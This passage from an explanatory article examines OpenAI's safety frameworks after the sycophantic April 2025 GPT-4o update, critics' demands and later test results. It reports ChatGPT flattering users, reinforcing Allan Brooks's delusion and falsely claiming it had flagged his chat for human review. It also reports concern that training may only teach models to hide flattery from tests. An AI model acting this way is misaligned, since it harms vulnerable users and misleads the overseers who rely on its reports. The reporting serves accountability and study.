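How much OpenAI gave up in practice is less certain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the company had ignored the fine-tuning promise all along. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI did train a research version of GPT-4o to answer dangerous biology questions without refusing. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such specialised testing only on older, less capable models.

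Keeping the promise would not have exposed the April update's sycophancy. Testing a version of GPT-4o trained to help with bioweapons can show how dangerous the model might become in an attacker's hands, but not how it responds to a user with a bad business plan. The footnote about fine-tuned models matters more because it covers routine updates and lets OpenAI assume that most of them are no more dangerous than the model they came from. That assumption is usually fair for bioweapons, but the April update showed that it doesn't hold for sycophancy.

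### The dispute over persuasion

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that OpenAI had dropped persuasion without even making it a Research Category. He accepted that society had to deal with much of the problem, but he did not accept that it could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He thought a preparedness policy should track such a danger long before it arrives. He suspected that persuasion had failed only the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. OpenAI never specified which criterion persuasion had failed, but it referred to the definition of severe harm in its explanation, so severity may have been the reason.

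Another critic, Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Her warning came closest to what happened later that month, but she was worried about harm to individuals, while OpenAI's definition counts victims in the thousands. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious, and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He said it remained to be seen how that would work in politics.

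The removal also had defenders. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn do not name, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than a chemical attack. The LessWrong post also supports the change but still expresses some concern about manipulation and deception.

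The reason OpenAI gave in the framework was that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people tell where content came from. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said OpenAI would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It also said that OpenAI's wider safety work covered many harms below the severe level. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

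A narrow framework is reasonable if other measures cover the harms it leaves out, but most of the measures OpenAI listed deal with people who use AI to influence others. Labels on AI-made content don't help someone who already knows they are talking to ChatGPT, and an investigation into misuse would not have helped when the model flattered a sincere user, because no one was misusing it. Of the listed measures, only the Model Spec addressed sycophancy directly, and OpenAI had no test for whether the model followed that part.

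## What did critics ask for, and what did OpenAI change?

Critics wanted OpenAI to test for sycophancy, to take its testers' doubts more seriously and to publish regular figures on users in distress. OpenAI largely accepted the first two demands and has since reported much better test scores. It made these changes in its ordinary launch review, outside the Preparedness Framework.

### Adler's case after the release

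Steven Adler, who had criticised version 2 of the framework earlier in April, judged the flattering update against OpenAI's Model Spec. The day before the rollback, he told Goldman that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

He complained that OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy and then released an update that broke it. This was separate from his objection to the framework's rules on fine-tuned models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* did connect the update with the framework. It contrasted the release with the framework's promise to "build for safety at every step" and judged that OpenAI had released the update prematurely.

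When OpenAI admitted on 2 May that it had run no sycophancy tests before release, Adler praised its candour and said he hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. In a New York Times essay that October, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he put the cost of checking for sycophancy at under $10 of computing power. That figure leaves out the staff time needed to interpret a bad result and decide what to do about it, but it is so low that cost can hardly explain why OpenAI had no test.

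Adler recognised that a test might not have settled much. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he asked what OpenAI would have found if it had tested for sycophancy, and whether the rollback had really fixed ChatGPT. He ran his own tests, called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "We're a long way from making AI behave."

He had told Goldman that a company that trains a model not to flatter people may only teach it not to flatter them "when it'll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research group on trustworthy AI, also told Goldman that a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. If they are right, a model that scores better on a sycophancy test may flatter people less, or it may flatter them in ways the test doesn't detect.

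### The Allan Brooks conversations

Adler's strongest evidence came from conversations after the rollback. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He spent about 300 hours talking to it and stopped believing the delusion after around three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

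With Brooks's permission, Adler analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and published his findings in October. He used classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, which OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly earlier that year. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

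These percentages come from a single conversation, which Adler studied because it had gone badly. Without the same figures for ordinary chats, it is hard to tell how well the classifiers would identify users in trouble. If they also flagged 1% of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI would have had five million people to look into. It could still have used the flags for a simple step, such as suggesting that the user start a new chat. Adler recommended such nudges because a new chat can help prevent a relapse, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

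Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly and told them that ChatGPT had severely affected him, so the company didn't need a classifier to find out about his case. The staff sent him generic replies, including advice on changing the name the chatbot called him. Adler thought they should have passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", which it has no ability to do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years but found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether it had added such a feature, and OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't. A spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had since used advice from mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

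### Other critics, and the case for moving fast

Ryan Lowe, another former OpenAI researcher, was glad that the company had published its longer account, but he thought training on thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, opposed using any reward signal from users. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on a math test produces some wrong answers, whereas a model that learns to cheat for users' approval will try to manipulate them.

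Mowshowitz proposed that if the expert testers collectively felt something was off, OpenAI should have to persuade them before releasing the model. He also wanted a test for every Model Spec rule that a model might plausibly break, and a serious effort to think of failures that no rule yet covered. He thought OpenAI tended to test for particular problems and miss the ones it hadn't anticipated.

Willison was more favourable and compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage. Engineers expect some outages and judge a company partly by how fast it restores service and how openly it explains the fault. OpenAI did well by that standard. It made a similar argument, writing that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

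Heavier checks also have drawbacks. If OpenAI had held back the April update, users would have received its improvements later or not at all. Taste in personality varies, so testers with a veto would sometimes block a good update because they disliked its personality.

But a company can quickly fix only the faults it knows about. Brooks believed what ChatGPT told him for weeks, and when he did complain, OpenAI failed to grasp how serious his case was. Relying on user reports therefore works much better for crude flattery like April's than for a delusion that develops in private. Cost is a reasonable objection to a veto, but a weak one to a test that costs less than $10 to run.

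### What OpenAI agreed to do

| Demand | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release (Adler) | Promised on 2 May 2025, with results published from GPT-5 onwards |
| Test every rule in the Model Spec (Adler, Mowshowitz) | Promised to improve testing in areas it did not yet cover, without committing to every rule |
| Give expert testers a veto (Mowshowitz) | Promised to block launches over qualitative concerns, but did not give testers the final say |
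| Stop training on users' approval (Lowe, Shear) | Kept user feedback, but said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily |
| Report regularly on users' mental health (Adler) | Published estimates in October 2025, without a schedule for more |
| Intervene in long, harmful chats (Adler) | Added reminders to take breaks and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models |

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat qualitative concerns about personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as launch-blocking, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

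OpenAI added the rule to its ordinary safety review but did not say how bad a model's behaviour had to be to stop a launch. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's reports on bioweapons or hacking with the Preparedness Framework's published thresholds, but for sycophancy they have only OpenAI's word that somebody considered the problem and found it acceptable.

OpenAI also promised to explain each update's known limitations and to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release. Volunteers may well catch an absurd reply about a business plan, but few of them are likely to be in a mental health crisis.

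The change to user feedback is harder to assess. OpenAI had blamed short-term feedback for the flattery, so giving more weight to long-term satisfaction was a natural remedy. It should help if people tire of being flattered, but not if they stay as pleased as the participants in the experiments on personal conflicts were.

### Did ChatGPT improve?

OpenAI's first published results showed improvement. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores from an offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of prompts. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a 64% reduction (lower is better). In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy became 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health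 emergencies.

Two months later, OpenAI published results from new tests that made the August model look much worse. The tests covered emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, and mental health. OpenAI ran them on the version of GPT-5 from 15 August and on an update from 3 October:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
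| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

A score of 1 would mean that the model's replies never broke OpenAI's policies. The August version therefore failed almost three-quarters of the mental health test, although it had done far better than GPT-4o on sycophancy. This supports Adler and Mowshowitz's demand for broader testing, because a good sycophancy score was a poor guide to how the model would treat someone in a crisis.

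As OpenAI cautions, the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The October scores may also make the new model look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI created the tests for the same launch, so its staff could have improved the model with those kinds of prompts in mind. It also used other language models to grade the replies. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard baseline tests.

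Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with a simulated user who showed symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

Testing still suits short exchanges better than long ones. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says the results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted. A fixed set of prompts can include a long transcript, but it can't show how a real person's beliefs change over three weeks. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't apply to a delusion like Brooks's unless he had also talked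 of hurting himself or someone else.

OpenAI has also faced pressure in the opposite direction. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* recounts that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Customers can now choose a "friendly" personality. In mid-October 2025, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He also announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler responded with his New York Times essay, which asked OpenAI to prove that the risks had gone down.

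### Users in distress

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among its users on 27 October, the day before the essay appeared. In a given week, about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

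Adler called this a small step. He wanted OpenAI to publish such figures regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data. He also objected that the company had given no earlier figures for comparison. Georgetown Law (2025) added that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates, and that OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Adler had already worried about relying on such disclosures, and Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning that AI companies tend to share information suggesting "they are on top of mental health impacts".

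The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, so many people would have been ill anyway. Mania or psychosis may also lead people to turn to a chatbot. But OpenAI can count only the distress that shows in what people write, and it says its estimates are uncertain.

A comparison over time would be more informative. In April, OpenAI moved its users to a more flattering model and back within about a week. If it still has the data, it could count the signs of psychosis and mania before, during and after that week. A sharp rise and fall would be better evidence of causation than any single percentage, although such a short period would miss harm that builds up slowly.

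Individual cases are hard to attribute to the April update even when the dates fit. Alex Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he had met through ChatGPT. On 25 April, the day OpenAI completed the release, he told the chatbot that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan reports that its first replies seemed to encourage his anger before its safety filters took effect. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Taylor's delusion had apparently begun before the update reached anyone.

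The lawsuits are also hard to connect to the April update. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). He died on 11 April, about two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have played a part. OpenAI said it was making it easier for users in crisis to reach emergency services and trusted resources. Seven more families sued that November, the Pulitzer Center reports. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. That complaint covers the model since its launch in 2024 and does not depend on what changed in April.

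### Manipulation returns, in a different document

In May 2026 OpenAI brought a risk close to persuasion, harmful manipulation, back into its published safety rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules for advanced AI, covers four kinds of risk: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

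OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The April update involved no strategy or campaign, so it fits this definition poorly, although OpenAI does not say these are the only possible examples.

The other three categories each have three tiers of risk that describe what a model can do, but manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This reasoning has some merit, because the effect of manipulation depends on how people respond, which a company can observe much more easily once they are using the model. But relying on monitoring also means that some users will already have encountered the problem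 by the time OpenAI detects it.

The new document sets a lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". If 60 people died after separate conversations with the same faulty update, OpenAI would have to decide whether that was one incident or 60. That question does not arise under the Preparedness Framework, which does not require the harm to come from one event.

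OpenAI now lists support tickets and press reports among the ways it may learn of an AI safety incident, and says that staff will triage and investigate such reports. This would be directly relevant to a case like that of Brooks, who sent warnings of this kind to support. Whether staff would now act on them depends on OpenAI's definition of an incident, which is in a separate response plan.

Google DeepMind has gone further on manipulation. In September 2025 it added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. That gives the company something to test for before release. But the threshold concerns misuse of a powerful capability, so a model that flattered sincere users would probably have stayed below it too.

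OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, and the older framework still has practical consequences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model was the company's first general-purpose model to receive the safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Neither the framework nor the new document has a threshold for sycophancy that would trigger similar safeguards.

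Altman mentioned mental health when he advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, writing on X that the company had seen a preview of the problem that year. In its May 2026 post on safety summaries, OpenAI said it might later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, two of the areas the Preparedness Framework tracks.
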